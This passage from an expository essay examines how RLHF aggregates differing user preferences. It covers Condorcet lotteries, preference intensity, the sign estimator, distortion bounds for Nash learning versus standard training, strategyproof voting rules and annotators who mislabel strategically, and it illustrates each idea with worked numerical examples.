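sum over y of p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, since any other choice would lose to it on average. The painkiller question therefore gets answer A every time. In a cycle of three answers, the probability of each is proportional to the margin between the other two. The drafted policies X, Y and Z formed a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery draws each a third of the time. This is fairer than letting the order of votes pick the winner, but the expected total loss is 77, compared with 69 if Y is always used, because the margins don't measure the size of the losses.

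A language model has too many possible answers for a developer to write down all the margins. According to Halpern and colleagues, she instead trains the policy by self-play, moving it towards answers that annotators would prefer to those from other versions of itself. This method handles duplicates better than Borda does, because adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change the combined probability that the lottery gives the answer or its copy, though near-copies can still change the result. A practical drawback of randomising is that a user who asks the same question twice may get a warning once and a refusal the next time.

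### How much a strong preference counts

Borda scores show how training combines users' rankings. A user's influence also depends on how strongly she cares, but not in proportion. Suppose β is 1 and annotators compare two answers. An indifferent annotator picks either answer half the time. An annotator with a utility difference of 1 picks her favourite 73 per cent of the time, which is 23 points more often. One with a difference of 10 picks it almost every time, or about 50 points more often, so she has only about twice the influence despite caring ten times as much. If she cared a thousand times as much, her influence would hardly grow, because she can't pick an answer more than 100 per cent of the time.

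Aouad and colleagues prove a more general version. They describe each user's utilities by a list of weights on features of the answers, and assume that the feature differences between sampled answers follow a bell curve. Standard training then learns a weighted average of the users' lists. A user's weight in that average is the mean of p(1 − p), where p is her chance of picking a particular answer in a pair. This is 0.25 for a pair on which she is undecided and about 0.01 for one on which she is 99 per cent sure. As her preferences get stronger, her weight falls at the same rate as her utilities grow, so her influence levels off at that of one firm vote. The researchers therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that, in the limit, training ignores the users who care most.

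Even one firm vote can give far too little weight to a user who stands to lose a lot. In the paper's main example, 70 per cent of users gain 1 from a new answer and 30 per cent lose M. If M is 3, the new answer lowers average utility by 0.2, yet annotators pick it 52.6 per cent of the time, so it gets the higher score. If M is 100, it lowers average utility by 29.3, and annotators still pick it 51.2 per cent of the time. Noise in the annotators' choices gives the minority some protection, because the lukewarm supporters pick the old answer 27 per cent of the time. With a large M, the new answer therefore needs the support of about 68 per cent of users to win, compared with just over half in an ordinary vote. Above that level, it wins however much the minority loses.

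### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a different way to fit the reward, called the sign estimator. Standard fitting chooses the reward that best predicts how often annotators will pick each answer. The sign estimator uses only which answer in a pair has the higher score, and chooses the reward that matches as many labels as possible. If every answer has its own score and the developer samples all pairs equally often, this is the same as Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters. Kemeny's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. In the painkiller example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 individual preferences between pairs, and B, A, C agrees with 10.

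Following the majority in each pair is right if users' utility differences are symmetric about their mean. We have seen why this holds when users always pick what they prefer, and it also holds when their choices are noisy. Let δ be the mean gain from answer B over answer A, so that one user's gain is δ + e, where e is her deviation from the mean. The share of labels that favour B is

P = average of g(β(δ + e)).

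Symmetry means that for every user with a deviation of e there is another with −e. If δ is zero, the two users' probabilities of picking B add up to 1, because g(t) + g(−t) = 1. They therefore average one half, and P is one half too. If δ rises above zero while the deviations stay the same, every user becomes more likely to pick B, so P rises above one half. If δ falls below zero, P falls below one half. The majority of labels therefore favours the answer with the higher average utility, whatever the value of β.

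The proof requires the differences between answers' utilities to be symmetric, but the paper only assumes symmetry for each answer separately. Suppose three users get utilities of 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 from answer A and, in the same order, 5, 6 and 4 from answer B. Each answer's utilities are symmetric about their mean, and A has the higher mean, 5.1 compared with 5. But two of the three users prefer B, and with β at 1 annotators pick B 51 per cent of the time. The proof does work if users' deviations are jointly symmetric across all answers, as they are in the multivariate bell curves that economists often use to model differences in taste.

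Symmetry fails in the 70/30 example, where the sign estimator makes the same mistake as standard training because more than half of the labels favour the new answer. It also fails in the examples of users with screen readers and users who stammer. In each case, a small group has much more at stake than everybody else, and all its members want the same thing. Symmetry seems more plausible for differences in taste, such as how chatty an assistant should be, where about as many people may have strong feelings on one side of the average as on the other.

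The developer can't check this with the labels she already has. If annotators pick the new answer 52.6 per cent of the time, it could be that 70 per cent of users gain 1 and the rest lose 3, or that every user gains just over 0.1. The new answer is better on average only in the second case, where the population is symmetric. She can't tell the two cases apart from single anonymous labels, so she needs several labels from the same people or a direct measure of how much they care.

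### A test on simulated users

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They took 43,834 pairs of responses from a public dataset on helpfulness and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely that person would be to prefer one response in each pair to the other. From these probabilities they estimated a list of 2,880 feature weights for each simulated person, and treated the average of the 200 lists as the correct list. They then generated noisy labels and compared what each method learned from them.

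Standard training learned a list that pointed about 63 degrees away from the correct direction, where 0 would be perfect and 90 would mean no relation. The sign estimator reduced the angle to about 41 degrees, and cut the share of pairs on which the learned reward disagreed with average utility from 12 to 8 per cent. When the researchers made the differences between people's utilities about three and a half times as large (twelve times the variance), the disagreement was 18 per cent with standard training and 11 per cent with the sign estimator. The estimator also did better than a more complicated method that sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward to each.

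The researchers point out that their simulated population doesn't meet the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. But one language model played all 200 people, and on a typical pair of answers, two of them differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given answer. This population probably contains few groups like the screen-reader users, whose needs are unusual and intense. An error of 41 degrees is also still large, and the low rate of disagreement suggests many of the pairs were easy.

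The method also needs a lot of data. The guaranteed bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many labels. And the method learns the order of average utilities but not necessarily their sizes, and the final stage of training uses both when it weighs scores against the penalty for drift.

### Learning more about each annotator

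Shirali and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's utilities by 100, and add 99 indifferent users for each original one. The average utilities don't change, but 99 per cent of the labels are now coin tosses. Larger multiples can bring the labels as close to pure chance as we like, whichever answer is best on average.

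Their correction therefore uses a little more information. It applies to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model and, in the ideal case, also favours answers by Borda score. Standard training treats the share of labels for an answer as if everyone had the average utility difference δ. With β at 1, a closer approximation is

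P ≈ g(δ) + ½ g″(δ) × variance of users' utility differences,

where g″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. To estimate the variance, the developer needs pairs of labels from the same annotator. If people disagree strongly, two labels from one person agree with each other more often than two labels from different people, and the size of the gap shows how much users differ.

In a small artificial test with three types of user, standard training favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average utility. Unlike the sign estimator, the correction doesn't require symmetry. But it uses only the spread of users' utilities, which doesn't show which side has the stronger feelings. In the 70/30 example with M at 3, the true average gain is −0.2. Standard training estimates it at about +0.10, and the correction raises this to about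 +0.17. This happens because the minority's large losses make the variance high, and the formula adjusts for high variance as if it masked part of the majority's gain.

With still more information, the developer can identify which answer gives higher welfare. Shirali and colleagues suppose that users fall into a few equally common types and that one annotator of each type labels every pair. The developer keeps only the pairs on which all the annotators agree. In the Bradley–Terry model with β at 1, the odds that a user picks the new answer are e^d, where d is her gain from it. Multiplying the annotators' odds together gives the odds that they all pick the new answer rather than all picking the old one, which equal e to the power of their total gain. The answer with higher welfare is therefore chosen more often among the unanimous labels.

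With ten annotators in the 70/30 example, seven gain 1 and three lose 3, so the total gain is −2. About 88 per cent of unanimous labels correctly favour the old answer, but all ten annotators agree only about once in 10,000 attempts, so almost every pair is discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training objective that works directly on the policy and is sure to find the best one must discard every pair on which annotators disagree.

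The researchers also tested the unanimous labels on a language model, Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The share of test pairs on which the reward model agreed with average utility rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. For direct preference optimisation, the share rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. However, they kept drawing labels for each pair until the three types agreed, which is easy in a simulation but would be expensive with real annotators. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical, if the developer can tell each annotator's type.

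All these ways of recovering intensity assume that β is the same for everyone. The developer can estimate only the product of β and a user's utility difference from the labels, so a careful annotator who slightly prefers warnings can give the same labels as a careless one who strongly prefers them. If careful annotators also tend to want more caution, the developer will overestimate how much caution is worth to users.

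## How much welfare can be lost

Majority votes and standard training can both pick an option with lower welfare than another. Some of these mistakes cost users almost nothing, while others cost them most of what they could have had, and a developer rarely knows which kind of population she has. Distortion limits the loss for all populations at once. For a voting rule f,

distortion of f = the largest possible value of (welfare of the best option) ÷ (welfare of the option f picks).

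*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) explains that "largest possible" means the largest across every set of utilities that fits the ballots. A rule with a distortion of 4 therefore guarantees users at least a quarter of the best achievable welfare. Utilities must be non-negative for the ratio to be meaningful.

Suppose 51 per cent of users get 0.01 from option A and 0 from option B, while the other 49 per cent get 0 from A and 1 from B. A wins the vote and gives average welfare of 0.0051. B would have given 0.49, which is 96 times as much. If A's supporters gained only 0.0001, the ratio would be about 9,600. The ratio has no upper limit, so the distortion of a majority vote between two options is infinite.

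The ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If the majority gets 1 from A and 0.99 from B, the gap between A and B is the same for every user as before, and choosing A still lowers average utility by about 0.48. But average utility is now 0.51 under A and 0.99 under B, a ratio of only 1.95. Researchers often fix the scale by assuming that each user's utilities add up to 1 across the options. A majority that barely prefers A then gets about 0.5 from either option, and the ratio in the 51–49 example is 2.9. Under this assumption, the ratio cannot exceed 3 when there are two options.

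### When only rankings are known

Fixing the scale doesn't help much when there are more options. Suppose three users rank four answers as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A | D | B | C |
| User 2 | B | D | C | A |
| User 3 | C | D | A | B |

D is everyone's second choice. It beats each of the others by two votes to one and has the highest Borda score. But if each user gets 1 from her favourite and next to nothing from anything else, D gives almost no welfare, while A, B and C each give an average of about a third per user. Borda and every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner therefore have infinite distortion, as Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed in 2006.

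Picking one of the favourites is safer but can still lose most of the achievable welfare. Suppose the rule picks A. User 1 might be indifferent between all four answers, with utility 0.25 for each, while the other two users split their utility equally between their favourite and D. Average utility is then 1/12 from A and 5/12 from D, five times as much. With m options, the same construction gives a ratio of 1 + m(m − 2)/2, which is 41 for ten options. It applies to any rule that uses only rankings and doesn't randomise.

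Plurality, which picks the option that most users rank first, comes close to this limit. Its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of users, and each of them gets at least 1/m from it, so welfare is at least 1/m² and the distortion is at most m². Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, count this result among the framework's drawbacks, since most social choice theorists consider plurality a poor rule. Even with randomised rules, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of m. A language model can give a practically unlimited number of answers to a prompt, so none of these limits would reassure its developer.

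### When utilities are distances

Much of the later research assumes that users and options have positions in a shared space, and that a user's loss is her distance from the chosen option. Distortion is then a ratio of losses instead of utilities, with the loss under the rule divided by the lowest possible loss. For many common rules, this ratio stays below a fixed number however many options there are. When a Condorcet winner exists, a rule that picks it has a distortion of at most 3.

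To see why, let w be the Condorcet winner, o the option with the lowest average loss, and D the distance between them. Users who prefer w to o are at least D/2 away from o. They make up at least half of the population, so the average loss at o is at least D/4. Choosing w instead of o doesn't increase these users' losses, and it adds at most D to the loss of anyone else. The average loss therefore rises by at most D/2, which is at most twice the average loss at o, so the average loss at w is at most three times the average loss at o.

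The ratio on the caution scale can come close to this limit if the developer offers only two settings, 0 and 10. Suppose 51 users want a setting just below 5 and 49 want 10. The vote selects 0, with a total distance of about 745, which is 2.9 times the total of 255 at 10.

However, treating preferences as distances rules out many ordinary patterns of preference. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one user likes both x and y, and another likes x, the second user must like y fairly well too, since all of them are close together. For example, a sighted user may be happy with either sentences or a table, and a screen-reader user may be happy with sentences. The screen-reader user would then have to be reasonably happy with tables too.

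### Noisy choices and a limited policy

Gölz and colleagues drop the map and assume instead that people's choices are noisy. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer to a prompt, and utilities can differ between users in any way. Each user's choices between two answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with her own utilities and a β that is the same for everyone. A user may label as few as one pair, but the main limits assume unlimited data overall.

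The developer must also keep the trained policy close to a reference model, usually the starting model. The researchers measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum over all answers x of π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where π(x) is the trained policy's probability of giving answer x and π₀(x) the reference model's. Turning an answer from a one-in-two chance into a certainty costs log 2, or about 0.69. Doing the same with an answer that the reference model gives 1 per cent of the time costs 4.6. The paper proves that the usual penalty for drift has the same effect as some limit on divergence. Distortion then compares the trained policy with the best policy within the limit, so it ignores any welfare that the limit itself puts out of reach.

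Noisy choices partly reflect how much people care. In the 51–49 example with a gain of 0.01, suppose β is 5. The majority then picks A only 51 per cent of the time, while the minority picks B more than 99 per cent of the time. B gets about 74 per cent of the labels, so the developer picks the right option. If β were 1,000, the majority would almost always pick A despite its tiny preference, and A would win.

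Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia had found an ideal case of this in 2011. If each user's utilities add up to 1, and she votes for each option with a probability equal to her utility for it, an option's expected share of the vote equals its average utility. With enough votes, the option with the most votes is therefore the one with the highest average utility. Bradley–Terry choices don't match average utility exactly because the logistic curve isn't a straight line.

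### The tangent and the chord

The limit on the loss comes from enclosing the curve between two straight lines. Write g for the logistic function, as before, and let d be the difference in a user's utilities for two answers, between 0 and 1. She picks the better answer with probability g(βd), which rises from one half when d is 0 to g(β) when d is 1. In this range the curve gets flatter as d increases. It therefore lies below its tangent at 0, which has slope β/4, and above the chord that joins its two ends, which has slope g(β) − ½. If we call these slopes t and c,

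cd ≤ g(βd) − ½ ≤ td.

When β is 5, t is 1.25 and c is about 0.49. A user with a difference of 0.2 picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time, which is 23 percentage points above one half. The two lines give a lower bound of 10 points and an upper bound of 25.

Now suppose she gets utility a from one answer and b from another. The probability that she picks the first satisfies

g(β(a − b)) − ½ ≤ ta − cb.

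If a is larger, the left-hand side is at most t(a − b) by the tangent bound, and this is at most ta − cb because c is smaller than t. If b is larger, the left-hand side is at most −c(b − a) = ca − cb by the chord bound, and this is also at most ta − cb.

The right-hand side is linear in utilities, so we can average it over all users and over the answers that two policies give. The first policy's share of labels against the second, minus one half, is then at most t times the first policy's welfare minus c times the second's. Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every policy within the limit. One of these is the policy with the highest welfare, W*. If W is the welfare under Nash learning, then 0 ≤ tW − cW*, and so

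W*/W ≤ t/c = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 2.53 when β is 5, so users get at least 39 per cent of the best achievable welfare. It is close to 1 when β is small and grows like β/2 when β is large. The proof holds for any reference model and any way the developer samples pairs, provided each pair comes up sometimes.

### Different populations, identical labels

No other method can improve on this limit in the worst case if each user labels only one pair. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing populations that produce the same data but have different best answers.

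Suppose β is 5 and there are a hundred answers. About 20 per cent of users get 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The remaining 80 per cent get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. When users compare the special answer with an ordinary one, the small group nearly always picks the special answer, while the large group picks the ordinary one 62 per cent of the time, so each answer gets half the labels. Two ordinary answers also split the labels equally, because everyone is indifferent between them.

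Every label is therefore a coin toss, whichever answer is the special one. If the special answer is the first in one population and the second in another, the developer sees the same data in both and can only guess. The special answer gives welfare of 0.20 and the others 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio approaches the exact limit as we reduce the large group's 0.1 towards zero, shrink the small group to match, and add more answers. The example needs many answers because with only two, the developer could guess the special one half the time.

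Shirali and colleagues' proof about anonymous labels allowed utilities of any size. If we restrict utilities to between 0 and 1, we can also work out how much welfare can be lost.

If each user labels several pairs, an unusual method might find the special answer from patterns within one person's labels. The limit still applies to any method that rarely picks a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other answer. To show this, Gölz and colleagues make the special answer slightly less attractive, which turns it into a Condorcet loser. Standard training and Nash learning then both avoid it, even though it is the best answer in the population.

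### What standard training can lose

Without a closeness limit, standard RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most the square of the bound for Nash learning. The proof uses the two lines twice because a Borda score compares an answer with the pool of sampled answers rather than directly with the best one. The Borda winner does at least as well as the average sampled answer, so the pool's welfare is at most t/c times the winner's. The best answer can do no better against this pool than the winner does, which adds a second factor of t/c.

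The true worst case lies somewhere between this ceiling and a lower bound that grows roughly like β. The formulas in the paper give these values:

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of standard training, no closeness limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
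| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |

The results also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, because they fit the same model to users' comparisons of anonymous AI systems. The top-ranked system could give users, on average, only about 1/β as much utility as another system on the list.

A closeness limit can make standard training much worse. Suppose β is 10 and a model can answer a question in detail, vaguely or with a poem. Most users gain 1 unit of welfare from a detailed answer, 0.1 from a vague one and 0 from a poem. About one user in 2,200 gains 1 from a poem and 0 from the others. Nearly all the answers in the training data are detailed, so vague answers and poems are rarely compared with each other. Poems win 0.050 per cent of their comparisons with detailed answers, because a few users prefer them, while vague answers win 0.035 per cent. The reward model therefore scores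 poems above vague answers.

This wouldn't matter if the trained policy could give detailed answers. But suppose the reference model gives vague answers and poems equally often, and detailed answers only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. With a limit of log 2, training can't make detailed answers noticeably more common, but it can and does replace vague answers with poems. Average utility is then less than a two-hundredth of what users would get from vague answers. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares poems with vague answers directly, and vague answers win 73 per cent of the time.

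Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to prove that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. Even at a fixed β, the distortion can be unlimited if the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently, as when a developer chooses to pair certain kinds of answer. They note that Chatbot Arena selects new and highly ranked systems more often, which makes its ranking harder to trust.

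### Sampling from the model itself

The poem example depends on a huge mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad standard training can be without such a mismatch. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that the mismatch causes the exponential loss.

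Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. When the strength of the closeness penalty is in a range the paper calls representative, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards is of order βB, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper proves both upper and lower bounds of this order, so some loss from a mismatch between the data and the reference model is unavoidable. If the comparison data come from the reference model, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

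The logarithm keeps the effect of a moderate mismatch small. If no answer is more than 1,000 times as common in one distribution as in the other, B is about 6.9, and a millionfold difference only doubles it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. In the poem example, if the reference model gave detailed answers once in a billion attempts instead of once in 10¹⁰⁰, standard training could make them common enough to raise welfare substantially, and the ratio would fall from over 200 to about 1.6.

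The two papers don't contradict each other. Both measure average utility when users have different preferences and make Bradley–Terry choices, and both keep the policy close to a reference model. But Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over every possible mismatch, while Oko and colleagues state the loss in terms of the size of the mismatch. Their versions of RLHF also differ, because Gölz and colleagues let the fitted scores take any value and Oko and colleagues clip them to a fixed range.

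Clipping can remove differences that depend on very rare events. In the poem example, poems and vague answers both score more than 7 points below detailed ones, but only about a third of a point apart. If the developer raised every score more than 5 points below the top to exactly 5 below, poems and vague answers would tie. The policy would keep giving both, and users would get about half of the best achievable welfare, even with the extreme mismatch. However, clipping also removes real differences between poor answers.

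A developer does better to have annotators compare answers from the model she is about to train than to reuse comparisons of other models' answers. Even then, standard training is less safe than Nash learning, because the lower bound of roughly β for unclipped rewards holds even without a mismatch, and at high β it is about twice the limit for Nash learning. Oko and colleagues' result gives only an order of magnitude, which leaves out constants, so it doesn't provide a figure comparable to 2.53.

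### Worst cases and ordinary populations

A distortion of 2.53 means that users can lose at most about 60 per cent of their welfare, not that they typically lose that much. Some populations come close to this limit, but they are peculiar. In the example with a hundred answers, a small group cares enormously about one answer, everyone else gets very little from any answer, and every comparison is a tie.

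The ratio is also highest when there is hardly any welfare to lose. With β at 5, if the large group gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer instead of 0.1, and the small group shrinks to 2.5 per cent of users to keep every comparison tied, the ratio is 2.53, but the best answer raises average utility by only 0.015. If the large group gets 0.35 and the small group is 42 per cent of users, the ratio falls to 2.0, but the best answer raises average utility by 0.21. The second population matters more to a developer who wants to know how much better off users could be.

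She can get some idea from her data of how far she is from the worst case. If one answer wins at least 80 per cent of labels against every other answer, the inequality behind the Nash limit lowers the ceiling from 2.53 to 1.9 at the same β.

The limit also tightens if users roughly agree on what they like. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies the tangent and the chord to each user's shortfall, which is her utility from her favourite answer minus the utility she actually gets. With unlimited data, the average shortfall under Nash learning is at most t/c times the average shortfall under the best policy. Suppose users would average 0.90 if each got her favourite answer, and 0.85 under the best shared policy. The best policy's average shortfall is then 0.05, so with β at 5 the average shortfall under Nash learning is at most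 0.127. Welfare under Nash learning is therefore at least 0.77, and welfare under the best policy is at most 1.1 times as high.

Brodkey and colleagues also simulated comparisons from people's real ratings of four coffees. Even for the group of drinkers that Nash learning served worst, the best fixed choice was on average only 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning gave them. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among an AI assistant's answers, but the result suggests that ordinary disagreements in taste can be far from the worst case.

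The limit depends heavily on β, and nobody can set β without first deciding what 0 and 1 represent on the utility scale. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6, at which a user choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1 per cent of the time. This gives a limit of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable. But at that β, a user choosing between two answers whose utilities differ by a tenth of the scale picks the better one only 61 per cent of the time. If she would pick it 90 per cent of the time, β is about 22 and the limit is 11.

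A high β is more likely when the scale has to include severe harms, because everyday differences then take up only a small part of the scale. In Aouad and colleagues' example, 70 per cent of users gain 1 from a new answer and 30 per cent lose 100, with β at 1. Dividing these stakes by 100 fits them between 0 and 1, and multiplying β by 100 keeps everyone's choices the same. If users get nothing from the answer they like less, the new answer gives welfare of 0.007 and the old one 0.3. The new answer still gets 51 per cent of the labels, so standard training and Nash learning both choose it, and users get about one forty-third of the welfare they could have had. At a β of 100, welfare can fall short by a factor of at most 50, so this example is close to the worst case. Such a population is plausible if the new answer is slightly more convenient for most people and dangerous for the rest.

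The limits also assume that labels reflect what is good for users, apart from random noise. Dai and Fleisig suggest a broader kind of distortion, in which annotators give some features of an answer too much or too little weight, for example by favouring length over avoiding stereotypes. More labels would reproduce this bias more precisely, and the tangent and the chord would limit only the loss measured by what annotators seem to want.

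## Strategic answers and unrepresentative panels

People who know that their answers will shape an assistant may also give misleading ones to move it toward the behaviour they prefer.

Suppose the caution scale runs from 0 to 100 and three users have ideal points of 30, 40 and 50. If the developer sets caution to the mean of their reports, honest reports give 40. The first user can lower the mean to 30, her ideal point, by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median instead, reporting 0 doesn't help her, because the median of 0, 40 and 50 is still 40. She can change the median only by reporting more than 40, which moves it further from her ideal point.

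A rule is strategyproof if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use an old principle to describe such rules. Given the others' reports, each user has a menu of outcomes she could bring about, and the rule is strategyproof if an honest report always gets her the outcome she likes best on that menu. Under the mean, the first user's menu runs from 30 to about 63, and an honest report gets her 40, although she prefers 30. Under the median, the menu runs from 40 to 50, and an honest report gets her 40, the outcome on that menu closest to 30.

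If everyone exaggerates, the mean can end up far from the mean of honest reports. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, 70 per cent of a large population want 20 and 30 per cent want 90, so the honest mean is 41. While the mean is between 20 and 90, members of the larger group gain by reporting 0 and members of the smaller group by reporting 100, so it settles at 30. If the scale ran to 200, the same people would push the mean to 60.

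### Moulin's theorem

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which rules on a line are strategyproof. Suppose n users with single-peaked preferences each report an ideal point, and the rule treats all users alike. The rule is strategyproof exactly when it picks the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed points, often called phantom voters, which the developer chooses before seeing any reports. If she also wants the result always to lie within the range of the reports, she needs only n − 1 phantoms.

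With three users there are two phantoms. If one is at each end of the scale, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median, 40. If both are at 0, the result is the lowest report, 30. If both are at 45, the result is 45. In every case, a user who wants less than the result can change it only by reporting more than the result, which moves it further from what they want.

When strategic users drove the average to 30, the result was the same as under a Moulin rule with phantoms spread evenly along the scale. A developer who averages strategic reports therefore still gets a kind of median, but one that depends on where she happened to set the scale's endpoints.

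None of Moulin's rules takes account of how much a user cares. If the school administrator has five times as much at stake as anyone else, the developer can give her more weight only with evidence of this other than her own word.

### Thresholds that raise welfare

A developer who knows something about users' preferences in advance can choose the phantoms to raise expected welfare. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016) shows how to do this with a series of votes, adapted from a procedure of Bowen's. The developer starts at the lowest setting and asks users whether to stop there or go higher, moving up one setting at a time until enough of them vote to stop. By changing the share needed to stop at each setting, she can reproduce every strategyproof rule that treats users alike and adopts a setting everybody wants. The required share stays the same or falls as the setting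 goes up.

For example, suppose she knows from earlier surveys that ideal points usually follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, and believes that loss equals squared distance. At a setting of 10, users who want more are on average 10 steps away, and those who want less are on average 5.8 steps away. Under squared loss, a small step up matters to each user in proportion to her distance. The threshold r/(1 + r) from the vote between two behaviours, with r equal to 0.58, therefore tells her to continue only if more than 37 per cent want to. The same calculation at other settings gives:

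| Setting | Share needed to continue | Share needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | 37% | 63% |
| 20 | 57% | 43% |

In a typical population of this kind, 63 per cent of users want 10 or less, so the voting stops at 10, the mean, which maximises welfare under squared loss. Under simple majority rule, it would have stopped at the median, about 6.9. Users don't have to say how much they care, and none of them gains by voting dishonestly.

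The intensities come from the developer's expectations, so the method is only as good as her forecast. If this year's users include a few with much higher ideal points than usual, the thresholds won't adjust for how much higher those points are. Gershkov and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that the same approach finds the best strategyproof rule for other aims, such as maximin.

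### Majority rule as second-best

Asking users how strongly they feel doesn't work if they answer strategically. Suppose the developer asks everyone to rate the use of tables in the AI's answers from −1 to 1, and adopts tables if the total is positive. Everyone who prefers tables then has a reason to report 1, and everyone else −1, so the total becomes a majority vote.

Schmitz and Tröger prove that if a strategyproof rule for choosing between two options, A and B, treats users alike, the chance that it picks B can depend only on how many users prefer B. If reporting a strong preference for B sometimes made B more likely than reporting a weak one, a user with a weak preference would report a strong one.

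Economists call a rule second-best if it does as well as possible given what a planner can find out. Majority rule is easier to defend as second-best than as welfare-maximising, because a planner who could read people's minds would often overrule the majority, but a developer who has to ask them may have no better rule.

Majority rule is the best strategyproof rule if users' utilities are independent. In that case, it also does at least as well as any rule under which honesty is a user's best strategy only if the other users are honest too. Such rules can't make a user's chance of getting her way depend on how much she cares, so all that matters is how often users get their way, the quantity that Rae and Taylor studied. If a user who likes an option more also expects others to like it more, Schmitz and Tröger show only that majority rule is the best strategyproof rule.

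Other kinds of correlation can make the minority tend to care more, and majority rule can then fail. Suppose a proposed change to the assistant is equally likely to be one of two kinds, and the developer can't tell which. An "accessibility" change gives each user a 10 per cent chance of gaining 3 and otherwise costs her 1. A "convenience" change gives each user a 10 per cent chance of losing 3 and otherwise benefits her by 1. If one of three users supports the change, it is 90 per cent likely to be an accessibility change, which would raise total utility by 1, and 10 per cent likely to be a convenience change, which would lower it by 5. The expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the change is worth making even though two of the three users oppose it.

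A rule that always sided with the lone user would do well here, and each user would do best to answer honestly if the others did too. But the rule isn't strategyproof, because a user might do better by lying if the others lied. The best strategyproof rule here follows the users when all three agree and otherwise tosses a coin. More generally, in Schmitz and Tröger's model there is always a best strategyproof rule that follows a large enough majority and otherwise tosses a coin. How large the majority must be depends on how preferences are correlated.

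The second-best defence is weaker for a developer who has many decisions to make. Schmitz and Tröger cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that a planner can get as close as she likes to the highest possible welfare by linking enough similar, independent decisions. For instance, she could put 100 behaviours to a vote and let each user mark ten as especially important. A user who exaggerates how much one behaviour matters then gives up influence over another. A screen-reader user could use one of her ten marks on tables. But because everyone gets the same number of marks, the method would give too little weight to someone who has a lot at stake in 40 of the decisions.

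### Annotators who mislabel on purpose

Under standard training, users can benefit from lies more elaborate than exaggeration. In the painkiller example, the short warning (B) scores higher than the plain answer (A) because B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent. If two of the three users who like A best pretend to prefer a refusal to the warning, B's share falls to 50 per cent and A comes first.

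Annotators can hide how strongly they prefer an answer without ever misstating which one they prefer. The guarantees for Nash learning depend on people choosing less consistently when they care less. But when there are two answers, an annotator who slightly prefers one gains by picking it every time. If everyone does this, the labels show only which answer each annotator prefers, as votes would, and the guarantees no longer help.

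*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who label as if their utilities were different from their real ones. Each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the developer estimates everyone's weights from their labels. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both label honestly, A has a total utility of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer picks A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their weights on warmth cancel out. A's estimated total falls to 0.5, so the developer picks B. The first annotator's real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

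One annotator can do much more damage by pretending to care about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. If an answer she slightly prefers has a lot of this feature, her false labels can make it win even when it is almost worthless to everybody. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this can reduce welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero.

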